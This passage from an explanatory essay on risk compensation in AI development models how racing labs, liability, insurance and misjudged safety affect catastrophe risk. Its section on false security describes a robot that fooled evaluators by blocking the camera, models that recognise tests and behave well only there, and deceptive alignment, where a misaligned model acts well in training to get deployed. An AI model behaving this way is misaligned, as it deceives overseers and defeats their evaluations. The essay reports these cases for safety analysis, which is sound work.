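A common rule sets one research share for all three labs, chosen to maximise their joint payoff. If all three finish a month earlier, no lab's odds of winning change, and together they bear all of the added hazard. Their only gain is receiving the payoff earlier, which is worth 0.25%, so the hurdle is also 0.25%.

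| Case | Research share | Length of takeoff | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, prize doesn't depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two labs racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

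The common rule without a time limit is mainly of theoretical interest, since few governments would accept a delay of more than four years while foreign rivals caught up. The version with a 12-month limit is a more useful comparison, and it still lowers the risk by 28 percentage points.

If only one lab adopts the 0.06% share, it achieves much less. Its two rivals slow only from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. Gan also considers labs that publish all their capability findings immediately. They would slow to the pace of the common rule, because none could get ahead, and each would bear all the hazard its research adds. In practice, labs publish with a delay and keep some research private, so part of the race would remain.

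How much of the danger we attribute to the contest depends on the order in which we remove the causes. In the table, removing the contest first cuts the risk from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the total reduction. If each lab instead had to count all the hazard from its own research while still competing for the prize, the risk would fall to 33%, and removing the contest after that would account for only 39% of the total reduction. Labs race at 50% only when they are competing for the prize and don't have to count all the hazard they create.

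### What the labs do with better safety

Gan tests better safety in two ways. The first makes safety research more productive, so each month of it adds more knowledge. The second forces every lab to spend a larger share of its compute on safety. Both leave the hazards and the contest between labs unchanged.

| Change | Risk at unchanged speed | New research share | Risk after labs adjust | Offset rate |
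|---|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity × 1.25 | 63% | 61% | 66% | 0.26 |
| Productivity × 1.5 | 51% | 78% | 59% | 0.34 |
| Productivity × 2 | 32% | 95% (limit) | 44% | 0.29 |
| Safety share 10% | 65% | 59% | 67.5% | 0.25 |
| Safety share 25% | 46% | 75% (limit) | 53.6% | 0.26 |

The risks at unchanged speed and the offset rates in the last two rows follow from Gan's formulas. The two tests give similar results because they work through the same channel. In the model, half of the learning needs no dedicated compute and the other half has diminishing returns, so five times the safety compute produces knowledge only 1.6 times as fast.

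The offset rate falls again when productivity doubles, because the labs run out of customer compute to move into research. With 95% of compute going to research and 5% to safety, none is left for serving customers, so the labs can't raise performance any further this way.

Better safety technology is worth having in this race. Doubling the productivity of safety research lowers the risk by 31 percentage points even after the labs speed up, slightly more than the common rule with a 12-month limit does. A 25% improvement lowers it by only 9 points.

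### Why the offset is only partial

When safety research is more productive, each month removes a larger fraction of the danger ahead, but less danger is left to remove. At a research share of 50%, these opposite effects on the value of a month almost cancel, and a 10% rise in productivity lowers that value by only 2%. The labs therefore need only a moderate increase in research to bring the value back up to their hurdle.

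Raising the research share from 50% to 61% also saves the labs little time, bringing the finish forward from 18 months to 16.9. When productivity is 1.25 times the baseline, Gan's formulas give a risk of 72% even if the labs raise the share to their limit of 95%, so they can't bring the risk back to 75%.

Gan's labs all end up with the same system and can change only when it arrives. They can't respond to a safety improvement by building a more capable system or deploying it in riskier settings. In Trammell's model and the simple ratio contest, by contrast, a developer could use a doubling of safety technology to build a system twice as powerful at the same risk. The 26% to 34% offset in Gan's model therefore comes from speed alone, and a lab with more ways to use a safety gain might offset more of it.

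The model probably also exaggerates the response because its labs take the extra research compute from serving customers, and their payoff doesn't include revenue during the takeoff period. A real company that stopped serving customers would soon have trouble paying for its chips.

### Why a common rule also leads to more speed

Compensation occurs here even without rivalry. When productivity rises by 25%, the best common rule raises the research share from 0.06% to 0.22%, which shortens the takeoff period from 69 months to 58. The risk falls from 5.8% to 4.9%.

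At the common rule's slow pace, the labs wait until another month has little value, and more productive research gets them to that point sooner. A 10% rise in productivity lowers the value of another month by 33% at that pace, compared with 2% at racing speed, so there is much more reason to let the labs speed up under the rule.

According to Gan's formulas, the risk would have fallen to about 3.2% if the common rule had kept research at 0.06%. The offset rate under the common rule is therefore about 0.64, more than twice the rate for racing labs. As in the example of two rivals with a valuable technology, developers that choose together are much safer but offset more of each improvement. A high offset rate can be a sign that developers were already careful.

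### What happens if safety research is less productive

Racing labs also speed up when safety research becomes less productive. At three quarters of the baseline productivity, the risk would be 86% if they stayed at 50% research. But waiting a month never achieves enough to justify the lost time, so they go to the 95% limit and the risk is 89%.

Surprisingly, the offset rate can therefore be negative, meaning that the labs' change in behaviour adds to the safety gain. When the productivity of safety research rises from three quarters of the baseline to the baseline, the labs slow down, cutting their research share from 95% to 50%, and the risk falls from 89% to 75%. If they had kept their share at 95%, the risk would have fallen only to 81%. The offset rate is about −0.8.

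Better safety technology slows a race when it makes waiting worthwhile for the first time. It speeds the race up when waiting was already worthwhile, because there is now less danger to wait out. If safety research achieves nothing, delay only adds exposure, so racing labs would not choose it and a common rule would not require it. At half the baseline productivity, Gan found no equilibrium in which all three labs choose the same share.

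Which side of this line real labs are on depends on the productivity of safety research, which nobody has measured in units of hazard, as Gan notes in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*.

### Where the numbers come from

The main inputs come from a worked example in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for regulating US AI development. The example assumes three leading companies, a full-speed takeoff of 18 months and a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. Regulation based on independent risk assessments would cut that chance to around 40%. The group says it is "highly uncertain" about the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment, and offers the figures only as an illustration.

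In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) works out how productive safety research is by treating the drop from 75% to 40% as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff period. Gan acknowledges that this is a modelling choice and that it makes safety research productive.

The choice matters a lot for the offset. The AI Futures Project expects its regulation to work partly in ways other than delay, such as by giving companies a reason to use safer but more expensive designs and closer monitoring. If those measures account for part of the reduction in risk, a pause alone would achieve less. Suppose it cut the risk from 75% to only 60%. By Gan's formula, safety research would then be a little over 40% as productive as the baseline assumes. With the contest's sensitivity unchanged, the labs would already be racing at their 95% limit, so they couldn't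 respond to better safety by speeding up.

The assumption of a constant research share is also restrictive. Three quarters of the hazard falls in the second half of the capability scale, which a lab at full speed crosses in only about three months. The AI Futures Project points out that holding research to a fixed percentage gains most of its extra time at low capability, when time is least valuable. A lab that could concentrate its caution in the last few months might respond quite differently to better safety.

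Safety effort is fixed too, so the offset rates leave out crowding out. Gan explains that letting labs choose their safety effort would make little sense in this model, because serving customers has no value there and labs would move that compute into safety. The model assumes that safety gets 5% of all compute, which is 9% of the compute used for safety and capability research. For comparison, Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that about 6% of Anthropic's research compute went to safety in a sample week in July 2026. Anthropic called the figure conservative because it classed work as capability work if it advanced safety and capability equally.

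*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* is also a recent preprint by a single author, who used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and write the simulation code. The author reports checking all of Claude's output.

### Which changes break the fit

The 50% research share isn't a prediction. Gan assumes it and then chooses the contest's sensitivity so that racing labs will want exactly that share. For some inputs, no sensitivity can achieve this:

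- The full-speed takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months.
- The 12-month pause would leave a risk above about 49%.
- More than about 79% of the full-speed hazard comes from having systems in use, as opposed to training stronger ones.
- The risk at full speed is below about 11.8%.

A short takeoff concentrates the same danger in fewer months, so finishing early avoids more of it. With a nine-month takeoff, the value of a month peaks at a research share of 16% and falls at higher shares. A lab whose rivals choose 50% would then do better either by slowing almost to a halt or by racing at its limit. A takeoff that short is a realistic possibility, since Gan reports that the median forecasts from the AI Futures Project's model range from 9 to 18 months.

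The failure at low risk has a different cause. With little danger to avoid, labs want to go faster than 50% even without a contest. For example, at a full-speed risk of 10%, the value of a month is 0.63%, below the 0.75% hurdle three labs would have if speed didn't affect the prize. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk at 5% to 10%, though a full-speed takeoff should be more dangerous than the average future those researchers were asked about.

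When the fit fails, labs usually keep racing. If the contest keeps its baseline sensitivity, labs facing a takeoff of 9 or 12 months race at the 95% limit.

Gan also refits the model to a full-speed risk of 25%, but reports offsets only for the 75% case. The offsets for the 25% case can be calculated because the refit shrinks every hazard by the same factor and lowers the hurdle to match. A 25% rise in productivity then increases research from 50% to 61%, as it does in the 75% case. The risk falls from 25% to 20.1%. It would have fallen to 18.6% if speed had not changed, so the offset rate is 0.23.

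The result is similar only if the contest is made weaker to fit the lower danger. If the contest kept its baseline sensitivity, the value of a month would stay far below the labs' hurdle, and the labs would already be racing at their limit. Better safety technology then couldn't make them go faster, so the offset rate would be zero.

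## How much of the catastrophe the developer pays for

Gan's labs race partly because each counts only a third of the danger that delay would remove. A developer similarly counts only part of the danger when other people would suffer most of the damage from its mistake. The borne share is the part of a catastrophe's losses that falls on the developer that causes it. A larger borne share makes a developer more careful at any given level of safety technology, but it can also make the developer respond more when the technology improves. A policy that raises the borne share may therefore both lower the risk and raise the offset rate.

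### Why a careful developer may respond more

In Trammell's single-developer model, k is what the developer would lose in a catastrophe compared with having no AI, and S is the level of safety technology. The developer chooses a performance of S − k, or the performance ceiling if that is lower. Suppose a catastrophe would destroy 30 in total, not counting the gains from the AI itself. The developer's borne share is then 5% if k = 1.5 and zero if k = 0. Suppose also that the performance ceiling is 2 and that safety technology improves from S = 2 to S = 2.5.

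| Developer's own loss (k) | Performance before and after | Survival at S = 2 | Survival at S = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2, then 2 | 37% | 45% |
| 0.5 | 1.5, then 2 | 47% | 45% |
| 1 | 1, then 1.5 | 61% | 55% |
| 1.5 | 0.5, then 1 | 78% | 67% |
| 2 | 0, then 0.5 | 100% | 82% |

The developer with nothing to lose is already at the performance ceiling, so it can't use the improvement to perform better, and its offset rate is zero. The developer with k = 1.5 had kept its performance below the ceiling and now doubles it, which gives an offset rate of 3.7. The second developer's system is safer both before and after the improvement (67% against 45% afterward), even though its offset rate is far worse. The two become equally safe only at S = 3.5, when the second developer also reaches the ceiling.

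To prevent the response in this model, the developer's own loss has to grow as fast as the technology improves. In the table, when that loss rises from 1.5 to 2 while S rises from 2 to 2.5, the developer's performance stays at 0.5 and survival rises from 78% to 82%, which is the full expected gain.

### Who gains when the risk stays the same

A lone developer can't be made worse off by better safety technology, because it could always keep its old performance and be safer. With k = 0 and no ceiling, doubling S from 2 to 4 doubles the developer's expected value from 0.74 to 1.47, but survival doesn't change.

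Competing developers have no such guarantee, as the logit contest showed. In the ratio contest for a fixed prize, two developers below the ceiling gain nothing from the improvement, and any benefit from the extra performance goes to their customers.

If the chance of catastrophe stays the same, outsiders gain only if they share in the benefits of the extra performance. If it rises, they need a large share. For the developer with k = 1.5, the improvement raises its expected value by 0.12 and the risk by 11 percentage points. Outsiders would lose 28.5 in a catastrophe, so the extra risk lowers their expected value by about 3.1. To break even, they would have to value each unit of performance 11 times as much as the developer does.

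That is possible, since patients may value a new medicine at far more than its maker earns from it. But then a developer with a borne share of 100% wouldn't necessarily make the right choice either. If it paid for all the damage and received only part of the benefits, it would be too cautious.

### When a disaster hurts only the developer that causes it

A developer that bears the whole loss from a catastrophe still faces pressure from rivals. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, model a race in which a team that skips safety precautions loses everything if a disaster occurs, while its careful rival is unharmed. Precautions have a small cost and limit a team to speed 1. Teams that skip them work at a higher speed, s. The first team to finish wins a large prize, and teams that tie share it. Teams tend to copy those that are doing better rather than calculate an equilibrium,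 so successful behaviour spreads.

Let p be the chance that disaster strikes a team that always skips precautions. If the race is short and the prize dwarfs everything else, the payoffs per round of work, as a fraction of the prize, are proportional to these amounts:

- Two careful teams get 1/2 each.
- Two reckless teams get s(1 − p)/2 each, because they finish sooner but may lose everything.
- A reckless team facing a careful one gets s(1 − p), and the careful team gets nothing.

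Two careful teams do better than two reckless ones if p is above 1 − 1/s. But careful behaviour spreads more easily than reckless behaviour only if it does better against a rival that is equally likely to be careful or reckless, which requires p to be above 1 − 1/(3s). When p is between these two values, every team would be better off if all were careful, but reckless behaviour takes over.

| Speed from skipping safety (s) | Care is better for all teams if p is above | Care spreads if p is above |
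|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 83% |
| 1.5 | 33% | 78% |
| 1.1 | 9% | 70% |
| Just above 1 | 0% | 67% |

Cheaper safety reduces the speed advantage of skipping it. If s falls from 1.5 to 1.1 when p is 75%, teams switch from reckless to careful and the risk disappears. If p is 50%, they stay reckless, because a slightly faster team still wins the whole prize. The same fall in s widens the range of p in which teams are reckless against their common interest, from 33–78% to 9–70%. Careful and reckless teams tie only when safety takes no extra time, and then any noticeable risk makes care the better choice.

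More competitors make the problem worse. With five teams and s = 1.5, careful behavior spreads only if p is above 94%, and reducing s to 1.1 lowers that threshold only to 92%. A single reckless team can keep all the careful ones from winning the prize, and a larger group is more likely to include one.

A different kind of safety advance can backfire in this race. Suppose a technique protects even teams that skip precautions, lowering p from 85% to 60% with s at 1.5. Teams that were careful become reckless, so the risk rises from zero to 60% and each team's payoff falls from 0.5 to 0.3 on the scale above.

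Han and colleagues recommend leaving teams free to take risks when p is below the first threshold, because the teams then earn more on average. Their measure of welfare covers only the teams in the race. This is reasonable for a setback such as a failed product, but it would be a poor guide to a disaster that harms people outside the race.

The paper also covers disasters that hurt the careful rival. In a short race this doesn't change the thresholds, because a careful team that has lost the prize has almost nothing left to lose. In a long race, where teams live mainly on the income they earn along the way, it makes recklessness spread more easily. Take the paper's usual costs and benefits, with no chance of being caught. If a disaster hurts only the reckless team, a team that always takes precautions has the advantage when p is above 64%. If the careful team loses everything too, that threshold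 rises to 74%, because its precautions don't protect it from its rival's disaster.

All the teams in this version compete on similar terms. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) places the same game on networks where a few developers compete with many others and most compete with only a few. Reckless behaviour becomes less common for almost all combinations of risk and speed. On a regular grid, where every developer has the same number of competitors, the result is almost the same as in the original game. An industry with uneven competition may therefore need less regulation than the thresholds suggest, though a handful of frontier companies that all compete with each other looks more like the original game.

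### When everybody shares the catastrophe

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, considers the opposite case, in which both rivals lose the same amount in a catastrophe, whoever causes it. Tan concludes that the size of the catastrophe then does not affect the decision to deploy, and that rivals may deploy a system even when they expect to lose by doing so.

In an example with invented numbers, two developers can each deploy a system at a cost of 10. The system has an 80% chance of being safe, in which case the first to deploy wins a prize of 25 and the other gets nothing. If it isn't safe, both developers lose 100.

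- The developer that deploys first can expect 0.8 × 25 − 0.2 × 100 − 10, or −10.
- The developer that lets its rival go first can expect −0.2 × 100, or −20.

Both would lose, but deploying first is better by 10. If each of them lost 200 in the catastrophe instead of 100, the figures would be −30 and −40, and deploying first would still be better by 10. The loss cancels out because it appears on both sides of the comparison.

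Under these assumptions, going first is better than following when the prize exceeds 12.5, but it is profitable only when the prize exceeds 37.5. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region". A worse catastrophe widens the region. If the catastrophe costs 200, the upper end rises to 62.5 and the lower end stays at 12.5.

Safer technology can lower or raise the risk, depending on the prize. If the chance of a safe system rises from 80% to 90%, the region shrinks to between 11.1 and 22.2. With a prize of 25, the developers deploy both before and after the improvement, so their risk falls from 20% to 10% and the offset rate is zero. With a prize of 12, they deploy only after the improvement, so the risk rises from zero to 10%.

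### Does the shared loss really cancel out?

The cancellation depends on what a developer thinks will happen if it waits. Tan compares going first with going second, which assumes that the rival is about to deploy. If the rival would wait too, there is no catastrophe or prize for now, and both get zero. In the example, a developer that expects its rival to wait would get zero by waiting and −10 by deploying, so it also waits. Racing and mutual waiting can therefore both be stable, and a larger catastrophe strengthens each developer's preference for waiting as long as the other waits.

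Tan accepts part of this. The paper describes a race already under way and contrasts it with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) in which two sides choose beforehand whether to race. In that model, restraint is stable if the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan also expects a leader to weigh the danger normally again if reliable monitoring shows that its rival won't be able to deploy for a long time. But the same monitoring could cause a final sprint once the rival is close to deploying.

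The loss also returns if the developers' systems aren't equally safe. Suppose a developer thinks its own system has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 60%. In its view, going first lowers the chance of catastrophe by 20 percentage points, which is worth 20 if a catastrophe costs 100 and 40 if it costs 200. As Tan points out, a developer that believes this will race harder the more it fears catastrophe. But if the developer gives its own system 60% and its rival's 80%, it thinks going first adds danger, and it will go first only for a prize above 50. This is another reason to value safety research that gives rivals a shared view of the danger.

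The third condition concerns time. In Tan's set-up, the chance of safety rises with time spent on research, but the comparison assumes that the rival's system would be only as safe as one deployed now. Suppose the rival needs a little longer, and its system will have an 85% chance of being safe when it is deployed. Waiting would then reduce the developer's expected loss by 5% of what it would lose in a catastrophe. With a prize of 25, a developer that was sure to lose the race would still prefer to wait if it would lose more than 200 in a catastrophe.

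So the shared loss cancels only when the developers are equally safe and one is about to deploy. Those conditions may hold in the last days of a close race, but this doesn't show that fear of catastrophe has no effect in the months before. The same conditions apply to Tan's prediction that a "warning shot", a serious but survivable AI disaster, won't slow the race unless it leads to new rules on liability or on sharing the prize.

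### Accidents that cost firms their customers

Companies already pay for much of the damage from ordinary AI accidents, because customers leave. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* models this kind of accident and explicitly leaves out catastrophes. In its example, competing travel agencies use a chatbot built on one provider's language model. An agency suffers if the chatbot gives its customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. Both the provider and the agencies can reduce accidents by collecting more safety data.

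Competition gives each firm a strong reason to invest in safety, since a firm with lower accident costs takes business from the others. In a market of five firms with fairly similar products (halfway between unrelated and identical), a cost reduction is worth 2.3 times as much to the firm that makes it as to the industry. The firms therefore invest more in safety than would maximise their joint profit. Rivalry has the opposite effect in the contest for a fixed prize. The difference is that here safety itself attracts customers.

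More competition doesn't always increase safety, because it also shrinks each firm's sales, and with them the value of preventing accidents. When the number of firms rises from two to five, each firm gains about a third less from lowering its accident costs. The provider has more reason to invest as the number of firms grows, because its work benefits all of them. Total safety investment behind each firm's product may therefore fall at first, then rise once there are many firms. The provider may still invest too little, because it has to bargain over its fees and gets only part of the benefit.

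Cheaper safety data never lowers total investment in this model. Suppose that doubling the data halves the cost of accidents, and that the firms do nearly all the safety work themselves. If the price of data halves, the firms buy 41% more of it, and accident costs fall by 29%. If they had kept spending the same amount, accident costs would have fallen by 50%. The firms keep the rest of the gain as savings, so the offset rate against unchanged spending is 0.41.

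Useful data from the provider crowds out an equal amount of the firms' own data, without changing the accident rate, until the provider supplies more than the firms would have wanted in total.

In this model, AI makes only a modest difference to each firm's costs, and firms can't use safer AI for riskier tasks. The model therefore leaves out most of the risk compensation in the other models. One form appears when the calculation includes harm to customers that firms don't pay for. Safer products sell more, so if some accidents are unavoidable, the extra sales can increase the total harm. Counting that harm can therefore lower the best level of safety investment.

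### Making the developer pay

Liability makes a developer pay for damage to other people, which raises the borne share. In the single-developer model, a liability that the developer can pay from its other assets adds directly to k, so a developer with k = 0 and a liability of 1.5 behaves like the careful developer in the first table. But a small liability may have no effect. At S = 2.5, the developer stays at its performance ceiling until its liability exceeds 0.5, and then starts to hold back.

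Liability can also help where better technology doesn't. Suppose developers compete in the ratio contest, with a prize of 1 and a performance ceiling of 1, and the developer whose system causes a catastrophe must pay a fixed sum.

| Liability | Survival below the ceiling | S at which developers reach the ceiling | Each developer's expected payoff below the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 2 | 0.18 |
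| 0.5 | 63% | 4.3 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 73% | 6.4 | 0.23 |

Survival still doesn't depend on S until the developers reach the ceiling, so the offset rate is 1 in every row. But liability raises the level of survival below the ceiling. The developers even gain from liability, because each benefits more from the other's caution than it expects to pay. Once S is high enough that they reach the ceiling despite liability, liability no longer makes a difference.

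Tan calculates how large a liability would have to be when both rivals share the catastrophe. If each would lose 100, a liability of 100 would stop them from deploying at an expected loss. It would take 200 to make them wait as long as someone who cared about both developers equally. The liability has to cover the leader's own loss as well as its rival's, because the fear of going second has cancelled the leader's concern about its own. Even a liability of 200 doesn't cover losses to people outside the race. A smaller liability still helps, since one of 50 raises the prize at which the developers deploy from 12.5 to 25.

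Tan concedes that no company or government could post twice the cost of global ruin. The limit also applies to much smaller disasters. Suppose a company has assets worth 20 and a disaster would cost other people 1,000. Even under the strictest law, the company can pay at most 20, or 2% of the damage. It also gains nothing from a precaution that would reduce the damage from 1,000 to 100, since it would lose everything either way. If the disaster itself would destroy the company, liability adds nothing to its losses.

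This limit becomes more important as safety technology improves. The careful developer in the first table holds its performance steady only if its liability rises from 1.5 to 2. If it has only 1.5 in assets, its liability can't rise, and it uses the better technology to take more risk.

Liability also works only if someone is left to collect the money after a catastrophe. Tan therefore proposes that developers put up capital in advance, in an escrow account or through a catastrophe bond, and forfeit it if they deploy a system without an independent safety certificate. They would lose the money whether or not a disaster followed, so the liability becomes a fine for skipping certification. A developer with a certificate pays nothing, so the protection depends on the certifier's judgement. A developer might also decide that winning the race is worth forfeiting the capital, so Tan would combine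 liability with a rule that shares the prize. In the example, guaranteeing the second developer 40% of the prize has the same effect as a liability of 200.

It matters less which company in a supply chain has to pay. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* finds that moving part of a fixed liability from the agencies to the model's provider raises the fees the provider charges them but doesn't change how much anyone invests in safety. Adding new liability raises investment, unless much of the added cost comes from accidents that safety work can't prevent. In that case it mainly makes the business less profitable.

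Compulsory insurance could make a company bear more of the loss than its own assets would cover. Suppose the company with assets of 20 must buy 300 of additional cover, and the insurer charges exactly what it expects to pay out. The premium is then 3 for each percentage point of risk. Reducing the risk from 10% to 8% saves the company 6 in premiums, on top of the 0.4 it saves by protecting its own assets. The total saving of 6.4 is 16 times what it would be without insurance, so the company has a much stronger reason to be careful.

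Insurance adds to the reward for care only if the insurer adjusts the premium to the company's conduct. If every company pays the same premium and the policy also protects the company's own 20, insurance removes the reward that was already there. Insurers normally set premiums from past claims, but there are none for catastrophes, so they would have to judge a developer's safety methods directly. If the insurer believes a new technique has halved the risk, it halves the premium, and the developer can afford a more powerful system, even if the insurer is wrong.

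## Safety that looks better than it is

A developer that overrates a safety technique will take more risk than it means to. Most models so far rule this out by assuming that developers know how safe their technology is. In *Notes on risk compensation*, Trammell drops this assumption and finds that a mistaken developer may compensate more than, less than, or as much as a well-informed one. The outcome depends on whether the developer misjudges the level of safety or the size of an improvement.

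### Wrong about the level, or wrong about the gain

Trammell considers a developer that always believes S, the level of safety technology, is twice its true value. In the single-developer model, it chooses a performance of 2S − k instead of S − k, where k is its own loss in a catastrophe. With k = 1, the chances of survival are as follows.

| True S | Survival, S judged correctly | Survival, S believed to be double |
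|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 37% |
| 2 | 61% | 22% |
| 4 | 47% | 17% |

Overconfidence makes the developer far more dangerous in every row, but it doesn't change how survival responds to better technology. When S rises from 2 to 4, survival falls by 22% of its previous value in both columns.

The developer in this example is wrong about the level of safety but right that it has doubled. According to Trammell, once S is high enough for the developer to build something, a misjudgment never changes whether better technology raises or lowers survival, so long as the developer is right about how much more performance the technology allows at the same risk. If it overestimates this gain in performance, it compensates more.

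Suppose a developer correctly judges S to be 2. A new technique raises S to 2.5, but the developer believes S is now 4. With k = 1, the developer triples its performance from 1 to 3, and survival falls from 61% to 30%. If it had judged the gain correctly, it would have chosen a performance of 1.5, and survival would have been 55%. The overestimate raises the offset rate from 1.9 to 5.8.

| k | Survival before | Gain unnoticed | Gain judged correctly | Gain overrated |
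|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 67% | 55% | 30% |
| 0 | 37% | 45% | 37% | 20% |
| −1 | 22% | 30% | 25% | 14% |

The developer in the bottom row thinks life without AI is worse than a catastrophe. It would have become slightly safer if it had judged the gain from the technique correctly, but it becomes much more dangerous because it overrates that gain.

The mistake can even leave the developer worse off, which can't happen to a lone developer that judges the technology correctly. With k = 1, the mistaken developer's true expected value falls from 1.21 to 1.20 when the technique arrives, though the developer thinks it has risen to 1.89.

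A performance ceiling limits the damage. If the developer with k = 1 can't go above a performance of 1, it stays there whatever it believes, and survival rises to 67%.

In the table, risk is lowest when the developer doesn't notice the safety gain at all. Trammell therefore suggests favouring safety work when developers underestimate how much it lowers risk. The extreme version would be to improve safety in secret, but he doubts this is practical, since a developer usually has to know about a technique to use it.

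### Child-resistant caps

Economists described the same mechanism before anyone applied it to AI. In 1972, the US government began to require child-resistant caps on aspirin and some other medicines. *Consumer Behavior and the Safety Effects of Product Safety Regulation* (Viscusi, 1985) found no downward shift in poisoning rates for the products with these caps. Viscusi attributed this partly to a "lulling effect", in which parents became less careful and, for example, left the caps off. Poisonings from related products without the caps increased.

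A parent may leave a cap off because it is hard to open, so an open cap doesn't prove that the parent has misjudged the danger. More recent evidence is ambiguous in the same way. CNN (2020) reported on a study of 4,496 calls to five American poison centres in 2017. More than half of the children under five who were poisoned by prescription pills had swallowed them after an adult took the pills out of the child-resistant packaging. The adults did this for convenience and might have known how dangerous the pills were.

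The rise in poisonings from other products is better evidence of misjudgment. A cap on the aspirin doesn't make an uncapped medicine safer, so a parent who becomes careless with both has probably overestimated the caps. But a family that keeps all its medicines in one cupboard might knowingly stop locking it once the most dangerous bottle has a cap.

The data are also disputed. *Child Resistant Packaging Saves Lives*, a safety alert from the US Consumer Product Safety Commission, gives a staff estimate that the packaging has saved about 700 children since the early 1970s, after allowing for the general fall in accidental child deaths and for changes in how much medicine people used. The commission has an interest in finding that its rules work. Its estimate doesn't strictly contradict Viscusi's result, though, because it counts deaths and he studied poisonings. A cap that slowed children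 down could save lives without preventing many poisonings if children swallowed fewer tablets each time.

Aspirin poisonings among children under five fell by 41% between 1972 and 1975, but the effect of the caps is harder to isolate because a limit of 36 tablets per package came in at almost the same time. Viscusi concedes that he can't separate the regulation's exact contribution from other changes in behaviour during the 1970s. The study shows how a lulling effect could work and gives some reason to think one occurred, but it doesn't establish the size of the effect.

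### How an AI system can look safer than it is

Guest and colleagues call the corresponding danger in AI a "false sense of security". In one of their examples, a robot being trained to grasp an object learned instead to put its hand between the object and the camera, so that the people judging it thought it had grasped the object.

In the single-developer model, a change that only makes safety look better is worse than no change. If S stays at 2 but the developer comes to believe it is 4, performance rises from 1 to 3 and the chance of survival falls from 61% to 22%.

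Partial protection can mislead people in the same way. Guest and colleagues imagine a language model trained not to give advice on using viruses as weapons. The people deciding whether to release it might think this training protects against biological weapons in general, although the model still gives advice on other pathogens. The aspirin cap similarly makes parents careless with other medicines.

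Tests become less reliable if a model can tell them from ordinary use, an ability called evaluation awareness, because it could then behave well in tests and differently elsewhere. Suppose one model in five is dangerous, and a test exposes 90% of the dangerous ones and never fails a safe one. A model that passes has a 2.4% chance of being dangerous. But if half of the models that the test would have exposed recognise it and behave well, the chance rises to 12%, and a developer that doesn't know this will still estimate it at 2.4%.

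The most worrying case is what Guest and colleagues call deceptive alignment, in which a model with the wrong goals deliberately acts well during training so that its developer will deploy it. In 2023 they described this as hypothetical because systems then didn't seem capable of such sophisticated deception. But a model's test results can mislead even without a plan to deceive, if it responds differently to prompts that look like tests.

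A safety benchmark can also mislead by measuring capability. If a more capable model scores higher because it understands the questions better, its developer may mistake a gain in capability for a gain in safety. The developer would then see no need to hold back, since each more capable model would look safer than the last. Comparing each model's score with the score its general capability predicts would help reveal the problem.

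Real safety gains can also mislead people who assume they will carry over to future systems. Guest and colleagues discuss Microsoft's Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney, which was blatantly misaligned at release. Microsoft could apparently have made it behave better with existing techniques. Guest and colleagues think it may have been good for the world that the company didn't, because the chatbot made more people aware of alignment problems and did little harm. Those techniques wouldn't necessarily have worked on more capable systems, so a well-behaved chatbot might have reassured people too much.

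### Visible problems and hidden ones

Wei Dai (2025), in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, generalizes this worry into an argument about which safety problems researchers should work on. A problem is "legible" if company leaders and policymakers can easily see or understand it, such as a chatbot that helps terrorists build weapons. An "illegible" problem is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot. Dai's follow-up post, *Problems I've tried to legibilize*, includes illegible problems such as the human tendency to neglect risks while trying to do good, and the need for AI systems to be competent at philosophy to help with safety research.

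The argument has four steps:

- Leaders are unlikely to deploy a system while problems that they can see remain unsolved.
- They may well deploy it while hidden problems remain.
- Solving the visible problems therefore brings deployment forward.
- Earlier deployment leaves less time to solve the hidden problems.

Dai concludes that work on highly visible problems has low or negative expected value for preventing an existential catastrophe. Making a hidden problem visible is almost as good as solving it, because leaders will then wait for a solution.

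Readers mostly objected to the first step. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, had called itself "MechaHitler". Another expected that competition would make leaders deploy a system even if they could plainly see a 20% chance of catastrophic problems.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much depends on this step. Suppose there is one visible problem and one hidden one. If unsolved at deployment, the visible problem has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe and the hidden problem has a 30% chance. Researchers have a 10% chance of solving the hidden problem each year. The table gives the total risk when the visible problem takes six years to solve, and when extra work cuts this to three.

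| What leaders do | Visible problem takes 6 years | Visible problem takes 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| Wait until they see no unsolved problem | 16% | 22% |
| Deploy after 3 years regardless | 37% | 22% |

If leaders wait, the extra work raises the risk by 6 percentage points. If they don't, it lowers the risk by about 16. On these numbers, the extra work is worth doing unless the chance that leaders will wait is more than about 72%.

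Dai replied that the argument can be restated in terms of whichever problems are likely to delay deployment. This makes the first step true by definition, but it doesn't identify those problems, and there may be few of them. Dai's alternative also depends on leaders waiting. If they are willing to deploy despite known problems, showing them a hidden one won't delay deployment, though it may attract researchers who can solve it.

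How leading companies behave today doesn't settle the question either. One reader thought current releases weren't very dangerous, so a company that ignores visible problems now might still stop for worse ones later.

Other replies accepted that leaders might wait but questioned the division between the two kinds of problem. Visible problems are often easier to solve, because researchers can demonstrate them in experiments. One reader argued that the best time for safety work may be just before systems become dangerous, when the problems are easiest to see. Another noted that work on a partly visible problem can make it more visible. Dai also acknowledged Paul Christiano's argument that aligning current models may be a necessary step towards aligning much more capable ones.

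One critic worried less about false confidence than about visible solutions that make hidden problems worse, and gave reinforcement learning from human feedback as the main example. If that is right, such work can do harm even when it doesn't speed up deployment.

### The dangerous valley

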